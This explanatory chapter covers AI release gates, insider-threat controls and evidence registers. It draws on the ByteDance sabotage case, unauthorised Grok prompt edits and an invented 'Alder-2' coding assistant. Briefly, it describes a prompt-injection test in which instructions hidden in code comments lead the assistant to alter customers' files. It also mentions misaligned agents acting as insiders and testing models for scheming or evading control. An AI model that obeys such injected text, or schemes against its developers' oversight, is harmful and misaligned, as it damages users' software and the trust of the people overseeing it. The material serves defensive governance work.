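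In an internal notice that November, ByteDance said the intern had tampered with code because he was dissatisfied with how the team allocated resources, and that he had wasted a significant amount of them. This accusation is ByteDance's side of a dispute. Chen, in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*, reports that the company sued him for 8 million yuan and a public apology after he repeatedly denied any wrongdoing. Yicai Global's *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern* dates the alleged tampering to June and July 2024, and the court's acceptance of the case to 25 November.

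If that account is right, least privilege is the most obvious missing measure, since an intern on one team rarely needs to change another team's training. Requiring a second person to approve changes to shared code might also have stopped him. If Jiemian is right about the method, code reviewers could have missed something hidden in a model file, so ByteDance would also have needed to check its shared models against approved hashes.

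A release gate would not have prevented the damage, because the intern interfered with research long before there was anything to release. Banerjee and Aarne call this kind of attack *model sabotage*, meaning an attempt to make a model perform worse, and consider it relatively easy to detect with benchmarks and performance monitoring. ByteDance's engineers apparently noticed that training was going badly, but they did not know why. A protected record of who had changed what could have helped them find the cause. A subtler insider could attempt what Banerjee and Aarne call *model subversion*, in which the model serves the attacker, and training might then look normal.

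### xAI's prompt changes

In the first of the two Grok incidents, in February 2025, the chatbot briefly censored unflattering mentions of Donald Trump and xAI's founder, Elon Musk. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineering lead, said a rogue employee had told Grok to ignore sources that mentioned either man spreading misinformation, according to *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI reversed the change after users pointed it out.

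Users also noticed the May edit, which made Grok bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that the problem lasted a few hours and that xAI did not explain how someone had obtained such extensive access. VentureBeat noted that the company also did not name the person or describe how the edit got past its review. Grok posted a reply blaming "some rogue employee", but a chatbot's output is not evidence of what happened inside xAI.

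Besides the extra checks on employees' changes, xAI announced two remedies in the statement that VentureBeat reproduced. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could review every change, and set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed.

Only the extra checks could stop an edit before it reached users, and xAI did not say what they were. Publishing the prompts helps outsiders follow official changes, but someone who edits the live prompt directly has no reason to update the public copy. To expose such an edit, xAI would have to load the live prompt from the public copy or keep comparing the two. The monitoring team could shorten an incident like the one in May, though users spotted that one quickly without it.

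xAI needed a way to enforce the review it already had. If Grok's servers had accepted only prompts signed by two authorised people, one employee could not have made the change alone. Cleaning up afterwards can also take longer than restoring the old text. Grok later expressed scepticism that the Nazis had killed six million Jews, and xAI attributed this to the same unauthorised change, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. If xAI was right, a single edit affected answers on a subject far from the one in the company's first statement.

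The table compares how the main measures would probably have worked in the two cases, given what the companies and the press have published.

| Measure | ByteDance, June and July 2024 | xAI, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Probably stops it, if the intern did not need access to the other team's work | Stops it only if the person did not need access to the live prompt |
| Separate people for training, testing and release | Does not stop it, because the damage occurred during research | Stops it only if the rule also covers prompt edits after release |
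| Dual authorization that software enforces | Probably stops it, if it covers shared code and model files | Stops it unless a second person agrees to the edit |
| Logs that staff cannot alter | Do not stop it, but could help find the cause | Do not stop it, but could identify the account |
| Leaver procedures | Do not stop it, because the intern still worked there | Probably irrelevant, because xAI's remedies concerned current employees |
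| Confidential reporting and a joint team | Might stop it, if colleagues knew about the grievance | Unclear, because xAI gave no motive |

### When an executive gives the order

Senior people can be insider threats too. Gardner and colleagues describe an executive director who wrote his organisation's cheques to himself, entered regular suppliers as the payees in the accounting system, and altered bank statements to match. Nobody else had to verify his changes. The guide recommends restricting executives' access, partly because outside attackers often try to trick them into giving it away.

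An executive at an AI developer may not need technical access to get something approved, because she can tell the approver to sign. If both approvers in a dual authorization depend on her for their jobs, their signatures may reflect only her decision, so at least one approver has to be independent enough to refuse.

Executives have legitimate reasons to overrule their staff. Engineers disagree about whether a test result matters, and someone has to decide. A company can allow this without letting executives bypass the release gate in secret. The executive would record an exception under her own name, with a reason and an expiry date, and the board would automatically receive a copy. If she instead asked an engineer to swap the model's weights quietly, the engineer would know the request was improper and could report it to someone outside the executive's chain of command.

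Insider-threat measures cannot do much about a bad decision that a company makes openly. Dual authorization would not have stopped xAI's edit to Grok's prompt in July 2025, because the company itself chose to make it. These measures are more useful when an executive needs secrecy, because each extra person who has to take part might refuse or report her. Gardner et al. also expect people to be less willing to act maliciously when doing so requires a colleague's help.

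### AI agents with staff permissions

An executive planning wrongdoing needs fewer human accomplices if an AI agent can do the work. Agents are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks such as editing code or running tests, and many now have permissions like those of employees. Banerjee and Aarne write that Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, reported that AI wrote all the code he contributed in December 2025. They list misaligned AI agents, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, as possible attackers alongside human insiders, states and terrorist organisations.

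Rex Booth, the chief information security officer of the software company SailPoint, would count machine accounts and AI agents as insiders. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* notes that CISA's guide does not explicitly go that far. Booth argues that when a harmful action is taken with legitimate credentials, it is very hard to tell whether it was malicious or a mistake. An agent may cause harm because of a flaw in its training, an ambiguous instruction or hostile text in a document it processed. Access limits and approval rules are useful because they work without anyone having to identify the cause.

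Some insider-threat measures are easy to apply to AI agents. Each agent should have its own account, with narrow permissions that end when the task does. If it uses an engineer's account, the logs won't show which of them acted. A developer should also keep a record of the instructions people give agents, since an insider who uses an agent to tamper with a model has to tell it what to do.

Separation of duties fails if an engineer asks an agent to change the training code and then approves the result herself, because only one person has been involved. A second copy of the same agent is a weak reviewer because it may share the first copy's flaws, including any hidden behaviour that an attacker trained into the model. For the few actions that require dual authorisation, both approvers should be people, and neither should rely solely on the agent's summary of its work.

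Suppose, in the invented example, that Alder uses an older model to run Alder-2's tests and enter the scores in the evidence register. The older model needs permission to add scores, but it should not be able to edit or delete them, or change the pass mark. If it breaks a test by accident, Alder will still have the original record.

Insider-threat measures that depend on human motives do not transfer to AI agents. An agent has no career to lose and no HR record that might explain a change in its behaviour. Developers therefore have to rely more on restricting what agents can do and checking the results.

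### What the measures cost

Monitoring people is harder to justify than restricting changes. Suppose one of Alder's 1,000 employees is a saboteur, and Alder monitors them all for a warning sign that 90% of saboteurs and 5% of other employees show. It will probably flag the saboteur, along with about 50 innocent people. Gardner and colleagues list disgruntlement as a concerning behaviour in 57 incidents, but a count of incidents cannot show how many disgruntled employees never harm anyone.

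At an AI developer, a manager with a launch date to meet may see an employee who argues that a model is unsafe as disgruntled. If staff expect to be investigated for objecting, fewer objections will reach the people who decide on release. A developer can reduce this risk by monitoring changes to weights, data, prompts and filters more closely than conversations between employees. It should also keep the people who receive safety concerns separate from those who investigate suspected insider threats.

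Privacy law also limits monitoring. Gardner and colleagues note that the European Union's data protection rules restrict reusing personal data for a new purpose, and that an insider-risk programme should collect only the data it needs. They also report that insiders tend to misbehave less where employees feel supported by their organisation. Better management may not be the cause of this correlation, but treating staff well does not discourage them from speaking up.

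Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that controls on changes can slow work down, and researchers who run many experiments a day could not wait for two people to approve each one. A developer could log experiments and require dual authorization only for the final training data, the signed weights, publication and changes to the live product. Early research would remain more exposed to sabotage like that alleged at ByteDance, but that risk may be acceptable for experiments the team can repeat.

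Emergencies need a faster route. If a chatbot starts producing harmful answers at three in the morning, the engineer on call should be able to switch it off or restore an earlier bundle that is still approved. Introducing a new prompt should still require two people.

Gardner and colleagues recognise that small companies may not have enough staff to divide the work. A five-person developer might have one engineer who both trains and tests its models. The company can still require a second person to sign the bundle before publication, and pay someone outside the company to choose some of the tests.

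## How is a release gate designed?

An organisation has to design most of a release gate before anyone sees a test result. That means deciding exactly what needs approval, which conditions apply, who makes the decision and which outcomes are possible.

### Fixing the release bundle

The first step is to freeze the release bundle. Someone writes a *manifest*, a file that lists every part of the bundle with its hash, and then hashes the manifest to get a single identifier for the whole bundle. Nobody can hash an outside service, such as another company's web search, so the manifest must list its name, version and permissions instead.

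*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a paper on improving a small language model through further training, describes a fuller manifest that records the datasets, the training settings, the earlier release that the new one came from and the complete report from the release gate. The software never overwrites a release, so an engineer who wants to correct one has to create a new release and take it through the gate. It also blocks unrestricted distribution of a model unless the terms on everything that went into it allow that.

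### Setting the conditions

Each condition needs a test, a pass mark and a consequence for failing. In the simplest scheme, failing a *blocking* condition stops the release, but if an *advisory* condition fails, the approver must explain in writing why the release can still go ahead.

*AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes a finer scheme for AI systems that look up documents before they answer. The team sets each measure to "observe", "review" or "block", and software works through the results for each test case in a fixed order:

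- If there are no results, the case is "not evaluable".
- If a measure set to "block" has failed, the outcome is a block.
- If a measure set to "review" has failed, a person has to look at it.
- Otherwise the case passes. Failures of "observe" measures appear in the report but do not affect the outcome.

Some failures, such as leaked secrets or personal data, block the release whatever setting the team chose, so a team in a hurry cannot downgrade a leaked password to an issue to monitor.

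A test that nobody ran is easy to overlook, because it produces no failures. Under the scheme in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, missing evidence can never produce a pass. *The Frontier Must Grow* is stricter and counts an unmeasured check as failed, with "not measured" as the reason. Either rule requires a list of expected results, because software can't detect that a result is missing without one.

A team might run an advisory test, dislike the result and dismiss it because the test was optional. *Structure Before Intelligence* (2026), which gives instructions for an AI reviewer of scientific work, sensibly rules this out. The team does not have to run optional checks, but if it does, the reviewer must weigh the results like any other evidence.

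RAND recommends checking the model code and test datasets for tampering during evaluation, and a release gate could make this check a separate blocking condition.

### Choosing the pass marks

A pass mark can be a fixed score or a limit on how far the model may fall below an earlier model's score. *The Frontier Must Grow* uses the second kind, allowing accuracy to drop by no more than five percentage points on the tests from each earlier release and two on a fixed set of general tasks. Such limits catch a sudden loss, but small losses can add up. If five releases in a row each lose two points against the one before, the last is ten points worse than the original even though each one passed. A gate that compares each release with the previous one therefore also needs a fixed minimum score.

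The organisation also has to decide how to allow for chance in test results. Suppose a filter blocks 95 of 100 malicious test requests. Its true rate could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%, so it is unclear whether the filter meets a 95% standard. With 950 blocks out of 1,000, the range narrows to about 93% to 96%. For the most serious risks, it makes sense to require the bottom of the range to meet the standard, which also encourages the team to run enough tests.

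An organisation should set its pass marks before it sees the scores. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act, applies this idea to the largest risks. Signatories write down and justify their criteria for acceptable risk in a framework, which they must confirm at least two weeks before a model goes on the market. A company may already have most of its results by then, so the deadline alone does not stop it from fitting the criteria to the scores. A better rule is to sign and date the pass marks before testing starts.

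*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) treats a release gate's settings, including its benchmarks, thresholds and rollout policy, as an artifact in the supply chain, like the model itself. An engineer who later lowers a pass mark from 95% to 90% can get a model released without changing its weights or its results. The settings therefore need a version number, a hash and two people's approval for any change.

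### Who decides, and what they can decide

One named person, with a named deputy, should decide whether to release a model. A committee can advise but should not decide, because each member may assume that a colleague has read the test report closely. A few other people, such as the heads of security and safety, should be able to veto a release but not approve one alone. Their silence must not count as consent, so if the head of security is on holiday, a deputy has to answer. Anyone who overrules a veto must follow the rules for exceptions.

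Four outcomes cover most cases:

- **Approve:** the bundle may go to everyone the release plan covers.
- **Approve with limits:** the bundle may go ahead with fewer users, fewer tools or a shorter period than the team asked for.
- **Hold:** the bundle waits for a specific piece of evidence, which a named person must supply by a set date.
- **Reject:** this bundle may not go ahead, although the team can return with a different one.

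In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues recommend considering changes to the deployment plan as an alternative to refusing deployment. They warn that even a restricted release could be too dangerous if a model is capable enough and poorly aligned with what its developers want. Limits also have to be enforceable, such as a 50-customer cap applied by software rather than an instruction to "use with care".

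Software can sort the clear cases from the doubtful ones. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a system that promotes an application only if it meets its targets on all five measures of quality. The system rejects the application if any score is below a critical line, for example 70% of the target, and holds it if a score misses its target but none is below that line. With a target of 90%, the line would be 63%, so a score of 85% would mean a hold and a score of 60% a rejection. The engineering team examines the held releases. For a risky model, people outside that team should also have to approve a held release.

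Teams should not be able to turn a rejection into an approval by repeating the test. If a bad model has a 10% chance of passing a noisy test, it has about a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts, so the approver needs to see every attempt. Similarly, Shevlane and colleagues think fixes should address the underlying fault rather than superficially change how the model scores.

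### Recording the decision and checking what ships

The approver records the decision and the reasons for it, and anyone who disagreed adds their objections in their own words. If an engineer predicted a fault that later appears, the company can use the record to find out why the approver discounted the warning. The next approver can also learn from predicted faults that never appeared.

Someone then has to make sure that the approved bundle is the one that goes live. Publishing software can check this by comparing hashes, but it also matters which release the new one replaces. Suppose tests show that Release B is at least as safe as Release A, which is live, but another team replaces A with an improved version before B goes out. Nobody has compared B with that version, so B might undo the improvement. The software in *The Frontier Must Grow* prevents this by switching to a new release only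 if the live release is still the one the gate compared it with.

The publishing software's rollback command restores the release from which the current one was trained, and won't run if there is none. A company's first model has no earlier release to restore, so its approver should ask for a tested way to switch it off. Checks also need to continue after launch, because an engineer can change a setting on a live server without using the publishing software.

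### Why one gate is not enough

Most developers need gates at four points, because a single gate before public release would come too late to prevent some harms. By then a company has spent most of the money, its staff may have used the model for months, and customers may be expecting it.

The gate before training covers the data, the code and the plan for testing. There is no model to test yet, so Shevlane and colleagues suggest studying weaker models for early warnings and trying to forecast how the planned one will behave. If the results are worrying, the developer should delay the run, or pause it if it has started. To make stopping easier, they advise developers to line up other work for computers left idle by a pause and to avoid firm promises about launch dates.

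Datasets and downloaded models need checking before they enter training. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes software that checks file formats, scans for dangerous code, and verifies signatures and provenance records where they exist. The software then allows, quarantines or blocks each item and keeps a record. Many items will have no signature, so the organisation has to decide in advance whether to quarantine unsigned ones.

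Another gate comes before staff start using the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommends first testing whether the model can scheme, meaning covertly pursue goals its developers did not intend, or evade their control. The developer commits beforehand to *tripwires*, results that oblige it to add protections. The paper notes that many leading companies already have such policies for models they release externally, and argues for extending them to internal use.

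A model that staff use internally could pass its faults to later models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) gives the examples of models that help build the training pipeline for their successors or generate the training data. The paper suggests disclosing how many of a model's changes people review and how long the model works without human direction. An approver could set limits on both.

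An organisation should do its fullest assessment before outside release, and it can then release the model in stages. Shevlane and colleagues recommend widening access gradually as evidence of safety accumulates. Early use can reveal rare faults that tests miss. If a coding assistant does something harmful in one session out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 sessions has about a 10% chance of including a harmful session, while a trial with 30,000 sessions has about a 95% chance. The trial only helps if someone would notice the harm, and the approver still has to decide whether to move to the next stage.

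The last gate covers changes after release. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories run lighter evaluations at trigger points they choose in advance. These triggers can depend on time, computing power, stage of development, who has access, or what the model can do. Signatories can reuse parts of an earlier assessment that still apply, so a small change does not require months of work.

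### Which changes reopen which gate

A simple rule is to reopen the earliest gate whose evidence the change puts in doubt, then repeat any later gates that relied on it. The rule gives the following results for common changes.

| Change | Gate to reopen | Main evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| New training run or new data source | Before training | Data checks, then all tests of the new model |
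| Fine-tuning, merging or compressing the weights | Before internal deployment | All tests of the model's behaviour |
| New tool, or wider permissions for an old one | Before outside release | Misuse tests with the tool switched on |
| New customer group with different risks | Before outside release | Tests of that use, monitoring and limits |
| New system prompt or filter setting | Later changes | Automated tests of the whole bundle |
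| Publishing the weights of a hosted model | Before outside release | Tests without the filters, and after hostile fine-tuning |
| Incident that contradicts a test result | The gate that relied on the result | The test itself, then the decision |

When an organisation reopens a gate for a live model, it can usually keep the current bundle in service while people assess the new one. This may not apply after an incident, because the incident casts doubt on the bundle that customers are using.

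Some changes are too small to need a meeting. A colleague and a set of automatic tests can check a spelling correction in a system prompt. But 20 small edits can together change a product considerably, so the company should repeat the full tests after a fixed number of edits or a fixed period, whichever comes first.

Outside suppliers can also change a product without telling anyone. *Implementing technology change*, a report by the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reviews more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made to their systems in 2019. The FCA found that most of the firms did not effectively track changes by third parties, although such changes caused over 20% of the incidents at those third parties. A company whose model uses an outside search tool should require notice of changes in the contract and run a few tests every day in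 case the supplier fails to give notice.

### Exceptions and emergencies

The person who grants an exception should be senior to the usual approver and should not manage the team that wants it. Some conditions should allow no exceptions. For instance, if the bundle's hash does not match, nobody knows what the exception would cover.

Each exception needs a *compensating control*, a different safeguard that reduces the same risk until the team fixes the problem. If a malware filter works badly in Portuguese, the company could switch off Portuguese support. Watching the logs more closely is weaker, because someone may have the malware before anyone reads the logs. The team should test the compensating control as carefully as it would have tested the original safeguard.

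The expiry date has to trigger something automatically, such as switching off the feature, because people tend to ignore reminders. Renewal should require fresh evidence and a more senior approver.

A cap on open exceptions, say three per product, limits their combined burden, which is easy to miss when each is approved separately. For example, three exceptions might all rely on the same two-person monitoring team, which could handle any one of them but not all three. At the cap, the company has to close one exception before it opens another. It should also count how often it grants an exception to each condition. If five releases in a row needed one for the same test, either the pass mark is wrong or the company has stopped taking that risk seriously.

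People can abuse a faster route for urgent fixes. Emergency changes made up 3–5% of all changes in the FCA's sample, but almost 20% at some firms. About 1.5% of emergency changes caused a new incident, a slightly lower rate than for other changes. The FCA suggests that staff may have taken particular care, or that an incident was already open and nobody logged a second one, so the figure is only weak evidence that hurried changes are safe.

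For a model, the emergency route could require two people and a short set of blocking tests. The fix would expire after 72 hours unless it had passed the ordinary gate. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, a guide from a Google Cloud research programme on software delivery, advises making the ordinary process fast enough to handle emergencies too. That is realistic for a prompt edit with automatic tests, but less so for new weights, which may need weeks of testing.

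### The Alder-2 decision

In the invented example, Alder has signed six conditions for the outside release of Alder-2. It has already fine-tuned the model again without the batch of code that its contractor could not trace. The results follow.

| Condition | Type | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bundle matches the one that staff tested | Blocking | Every hash matches | Pass |
| All fine-tuning data has a known source | Blocking | No untraced batches | Pass |
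| The assistant refuses requests for malware | Blocking | At least 980 of 1,000 | Pass: 991 |
| The assistant does not change files on the orders of text hidden in them | Blocking | At most 4 failures in 400 | Fail: 22 |
| Staff can restore the previous product | Blocking | Within 30 minutes, without warning | Pass: 18 minutes |
| The assistant solves ordinary programming tasks | Advisory | At most 2 points below the previous model | Pass: 3 points above |

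The failure matters because programmers often download code from strangers. An attacker could hide an instruction in a comment, and the assistant might obey it and alter the customer's other files.

The product lead asks for a 30-day exception, with extra monitoring as the compensating control. The approver refuses, because monitoring would find an altered file only after the damage was done. She asks for a different bundle in which the assistant can read files and suggest changes, but only a programmer can apply them. The engineers remove the tool that writes to files, compute a new hash and repeat the tests. The assistant now changes no files in the 400 cases, but it still suggests a harmful change in 19 of them.

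The head of security wants a hold. He argues that busy programmers will accept suggestions without reading them. The approver thinks that a small trial can measure this, and he agrees not to use his veto if Alder records his objection. She approves the new bundle with limits:

- Only 40 customers may use it, for six weeks.
- The assistant must show every suggested change separately, with the file it would affect.
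- Alder will plant harmless test suggestions at customers that agree to it, and count how many their programmers accept.
- Alder will withdraw the product if it confirms a single case of the assistant writing a hidden way past a password check.

No exception is open, because the new bundle meets the condition as Alder wrote it. But the condition covered only changes the assistant makes itself, and the 19 harmful suggestions show it was too narrow. The approver accepts the residual risk for the trial and adds a condition on suggestions for the next stage. To restore the writing tool, Alder would have to go through the outside-release gate again.

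### Do approval boards make releases safer?

Many software engineers would object that all this slows releases down without making them safer. The best-known evidence is in DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), a survey of almost 1,000 technology professionals. Respondents whose organisations required approval from an outside board or a senior manager for significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest group for software delivery. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes, but did find support for the idea that extra approvals lead to larger, less frequent and riskier releases. Respondents with a clear approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group.

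Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, who similarly found that outside approval slowed delivery and was not correlated with the rate of failed changes. The FCA's data also raises doubts about boards, which approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed. At some firms, the board rejected none all year. Major changes caused incidents 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes.

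These figures are weaker evidence against boards than they look. DORA surveyed people at one point in time and found them partly by asking respondents to pass the survey on, so its survey cannot show that boards caused the poor results. Companies with many failures may have added boards in response, and DORA notes that organisations often react to problems this way. The 2.6 figure also partly measures delay, because DORA's groups depend on how often a team releases and how long a change takes to reach users, and waiting for a board lengthens that time.

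The finding on failed changes is more relevant to safety, but DORA's scale was coarse. Its best band covered every failure rate from 0% to 15%, so an organisation whose board cut failures from 12% to 6% would stay in the same band. The FCA had the advantage of using firms' own records of changes, but major changes are riskier to begin with and might have failed even more often without a board. A high approval rate may also mean that teams fix problems before the meeting. And the FCA found that firms whose governance arrangements had lasted more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents from changes.

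DORA's research mostly concerns mistakes that companies can reverse. It defines a failed change as one that degrades a service and then needs a repair, such as a rollback. Its top-performing group typically restored service in under an hour. If a company can fix a mistake that quickly, it is reasonable to release quickly and fix what breaks.

For a hosted model, the reply is only partly right. Alder can restore an earlier prompt within minutes, so DORA's advice to have a colleague review each change and to run automatic tests for faults suits most prompt and filter edits. Asking a board to read each edit would waste its time. However, withdrawing a model does not undo what it has already done. If Alder-2 wrote weak password checks for a month, they would remain in customers' software after Alder switched it off.

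The case for taking longer over a release decision is strongest when the weights will be published. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability the day after publication can warn people, but it cannot recall the weights. Spending an extra month on the decision does little harm compared with a permanent mistake.

A board may still miss a mistake that would be permanent, and a board that approves everything is no more useful for model weights than for payment software. A developer can test its board by occasionally submitting a release file with a serious planted fault, such as a missing test result, and seeing whether anyone objects. It can also count how often the board changes a release plan, since a board that adds useful limits may seldom need to reject anything.

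The board also needs few enough decisions to study each one properly, and AI may make this harder. The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) drew on survey responses from nearly 5,000 technology professionals. According to Google Cloud (2025), it found that AI adoption was still associated with less stable software delivery, and that more changes lead to instability where testing and version control are weak. Automatic checks can handle a high volume of changes better than a committee can. DORA would reserve boards for decisions that trade speed against business risk, and publishing a model's weights is clearly one.

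## What goes into an evidence register?

The people at a release gate rarely watch the tests they rely on. They read an entry in the evidence register, perhaps weeks later, and judge whether the result holds for the bundle they are about to approve. The entry needs enough detail for them to find the evidence, decide how far to trust it and know whom to ask about it.

### The fields of an entry

| Field | What it records | Why the approver needs it |
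|---|---|---|
| Claim | One statement that a test could prove wrong | Nobody can test "the model is safe" |
| Control | The safeguard that the claim depends on | When someone changes the safeguard, the owner can find every claim to recheck |
| Evidence | A link to the raw results, with their hash | A summary can leave out awkward results |
| Version tested | The hash of the release bundle | A product can keep its name while the model behind it changes |
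| Method and known limits | How the testers got the result, and what they did not cover | A test in English says little about Portuguese |
| Producer | The person or software that produced the evidence | A team that tests its own model has an interest in the score |
| Reviewer | Who checked the evidence, and which parts | A reviewer may have read only the summary |
| Owner | The control owner | Someone has to act when the evidence goes out of date |
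| Date | When the test ran | The approver can compare it with later changes and attacks |
| Expiry | A final date, and any events that end the entry sooner | Old evidence otherwise looks as good as new |
| Open exceptions | Links to any unmet conditions | The approver sees them beside the claim they weaken |

The claim takes the most care to write. A claim such as "With the filter on, the assistant refuses at least 98% of malware requests in English" can be tested, and it clearly does not cover Portuguese. Each entry should make only one claim. If it makes two, a change to the product may undermine one while the entry still looks current.

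The evidence can be anything NIST would call an artifact, from a test log to a signed record of a dataset's origin. It usually belongs in storage separate from the register, because raw logs can be very large and may contain working attacks.

### How a register differs from similar documents

A *risk register* lists what could go wrong, how likely and how serious it is, and who is responsible for managing it. A company can fill one in without any evidence that its controls work. The risk register and the evidence register should refer to each other, so that someone reading about the risk of malware can find the latest test of the malware filter.

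A *model inventory* lists the models an organisation has. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), auditors check the inventory against training logs, code repositories and deployment pipelines. A model left out of the inventory will also have no entries in the evidence register, and no one will notice that they are missing.

A *system card* is a document describing a system, its tests and its limits, usually for outside readers. Booth and colleagues mention such cards as one form of model documentation. A card describes the system at one moment, and its writers choose what to include. If each figure in the card has an entry in the register, the company can find and correct any figure that a later test contradicts.

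A *safety case* is an argument. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, define it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The register supplies the evidence, and the safety case explains why that evidence is enough. In the invented example, Alder's case for its 40-customer trial of Alder-2 could have three steps:

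1. The assistant cannot change a customer's files itself. The register has an entry for this, with a test of 400 cases.
2. Programmers will reject most of the harmful changes that the assistant suggests. The register has no entry for this, because the trial is supposed to measure it.
3. If something goes wrong, Alder can restore the previous product quickly. The register has an entry for a drill that took 18 minutes.

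Even if every entry in Alder's register were in order, the argument would still have a gap at the second step. A register contains only the claims somebody thought to make, so someone has to write out the argument to find the missing ones. Delaney and colleagues also want developers to present the strongest counterarguments to their own conclusions. Alder's counterarguments would include the head of security's objection to the second step.

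For a model that a developer's own staff use, Delaney and colleagues recommend one argument about harmful actions by the model and another about harmful actions by malicious insiders. Each argument should consider whether the model or person has the means and motive to cause harm, and the opportunity to do so undetected. The developer only has to show that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI systems. This standard is realistic, but it becomes looser as public models grow more dangerous, because the same argument will then justify more dangerous internal models.

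### Making the record hard to falsify

Suppose an engineer wants to change a failed test result to a pass after the approver has seen it. If the register is a spreadsheet, he can change one cell. If the entry contains a hash of the results file, he also has to edit the file and replace the hash, which is only slightly more work.

A digital signature makes this much harder. The tester signs the hash with a private key, a secret number that only the tester holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Without the private key, the engineer cannot produce a valid signature for his edited results.

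He could still steal the key, sign a new version and delete the old one. An *append-only log*, where people can add records but not change or remove them, would preserve the original. In a simple design, each record includes the previous record's hash, so changing an old record breaks every later link. An administrator could rebuild the whole chain, so someone outside the team should regularly save a copy of the latest hash. The open-source library *Model Signing* can use a public append-only log from Sigstore, a software-signing project.

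None of these measures helps if the engineer falsifies the result before anyone signs it. For this reason, the software that runs a test should write and sign the record itself, with a key that the engineer cannot reach. SLSA (pronounced "salsa", short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification that applies this idea to building software. It has three main levels for the *build*, the process that turns source code into a finished package:

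- **Level 1:** the build platform automatically records who built the package, how, and from what main inputs. The record helps to catch honest mistakes, but anyone can easily forge it.
- **Level 2:** a hosted platform produces and signs the record, so a check can detect tampering after the build.
- **Level 3:** the platform also keeps separate builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key away from the steps that users write. This protects against tampering during the build, including by insiders.

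For a model, the equivalent of a build is a training or fine-tuning run. An engineer who fine-tunes a model on her own computer and types up the settings afterwards does not even reach SLSA Level 1. A company can apply the same levels to its test runs, although SLSA does not define levels for those.

A register should contain a signed record of what the official pipeline did, as well as any description of how the company configured it. Some companies would rather point to their access settings, and might argue that if only the official pipeline can publish a model, any published model must have come through it. SLSA rejects this reasoning because such settings are almost impossible to get right and keep right, and people nearly always end up with access they should not have.

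SLSA (2025) announced version 1.2 that November, and it was still current in June 2026. This version adds a separate track for how people write, review and manage source code. For an AI developer, that code could include training scripts and filter code.

### What signatures, attestations and bills of materials prove

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes three kinds of signed claim about a model. An integrity claim ties the model to a hash. A provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model. A property claim can cover anything else, such as the model's score on a test. Each claim is made "as attested by" some person or organisation, and the reader has to decide whether to trust that signer.

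Model signing mainly protects integrity, meaning that it lets a recipient detect changes to a model's files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which one signature covers a list of file hashes. The list can include weights, settings, datasets and the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model. To check a model, the recipient verifies the signature, recomputes each file's hash and compares it with the list. The recipient also has to specify whose signature to expect, because an attacker can validly sign a tampered model with their own key.

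CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. A second signature at publication is still worthwhile, since it shows that the model went through the official route. The recipient should check the files after downloading them and, ideally, again just before loading the model into memory.

A valid signature shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since, but it does not show that the model behaves well. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, but it goes too far in claiming that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". A producer can sign a model that it tested carelessly, and the signature would make it harder for the producer to deny having released the model.

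Google (2023) proposed applying SLSA to machine learning partly because signatures leave many questions unanswered. Provenance can show which dataset went into a training run, but not whether the dataset was good. SLSA also does not protect customers from a producer that intentionally makes harmful software. A package's SLSA level does not cover its dependencies, so a company could fine-tune someone else's model on a Level 3 platform without knowing how the original developer trained it.

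in-toto, a framework for making verifiable claims about how people produce software, provides a common format for these records. SLSA recommends it for provenance, and a developer can use it for test results too. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, each statement contains the hash of its subject, the type of claim and the claim itself. Software matches statements to files by hash alone. Renaming a model therefore makes no difference, but after even a small change to the weights, the old test results no longer match the file. The framework is still under development, so a company should record which version of the format it uses.

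On 12 May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its first guidance on the minimum contents of a *bill of materials*, or component list, for AI. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) reports that the guidance covers familiar items such as hashes, licences and dependencies, and adds the model's lineage, how its developer trained it, where the datasets came from and how sensitive they are. The guidance supplements ordinary software bills of materials. The US and partner agencies updated the minimum contents for those in July, in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a page from France's cybersecurity agency, describes the AI guidance as likely to be adapted.

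CycloneDX, a common file format for these lists, was at version 1.7 in August 2026. Its developers have announced version 2.0, which will record both what an AI agent is allowed to do and what people have observed it doing. A difference between the two would be a good reason to hold a release.

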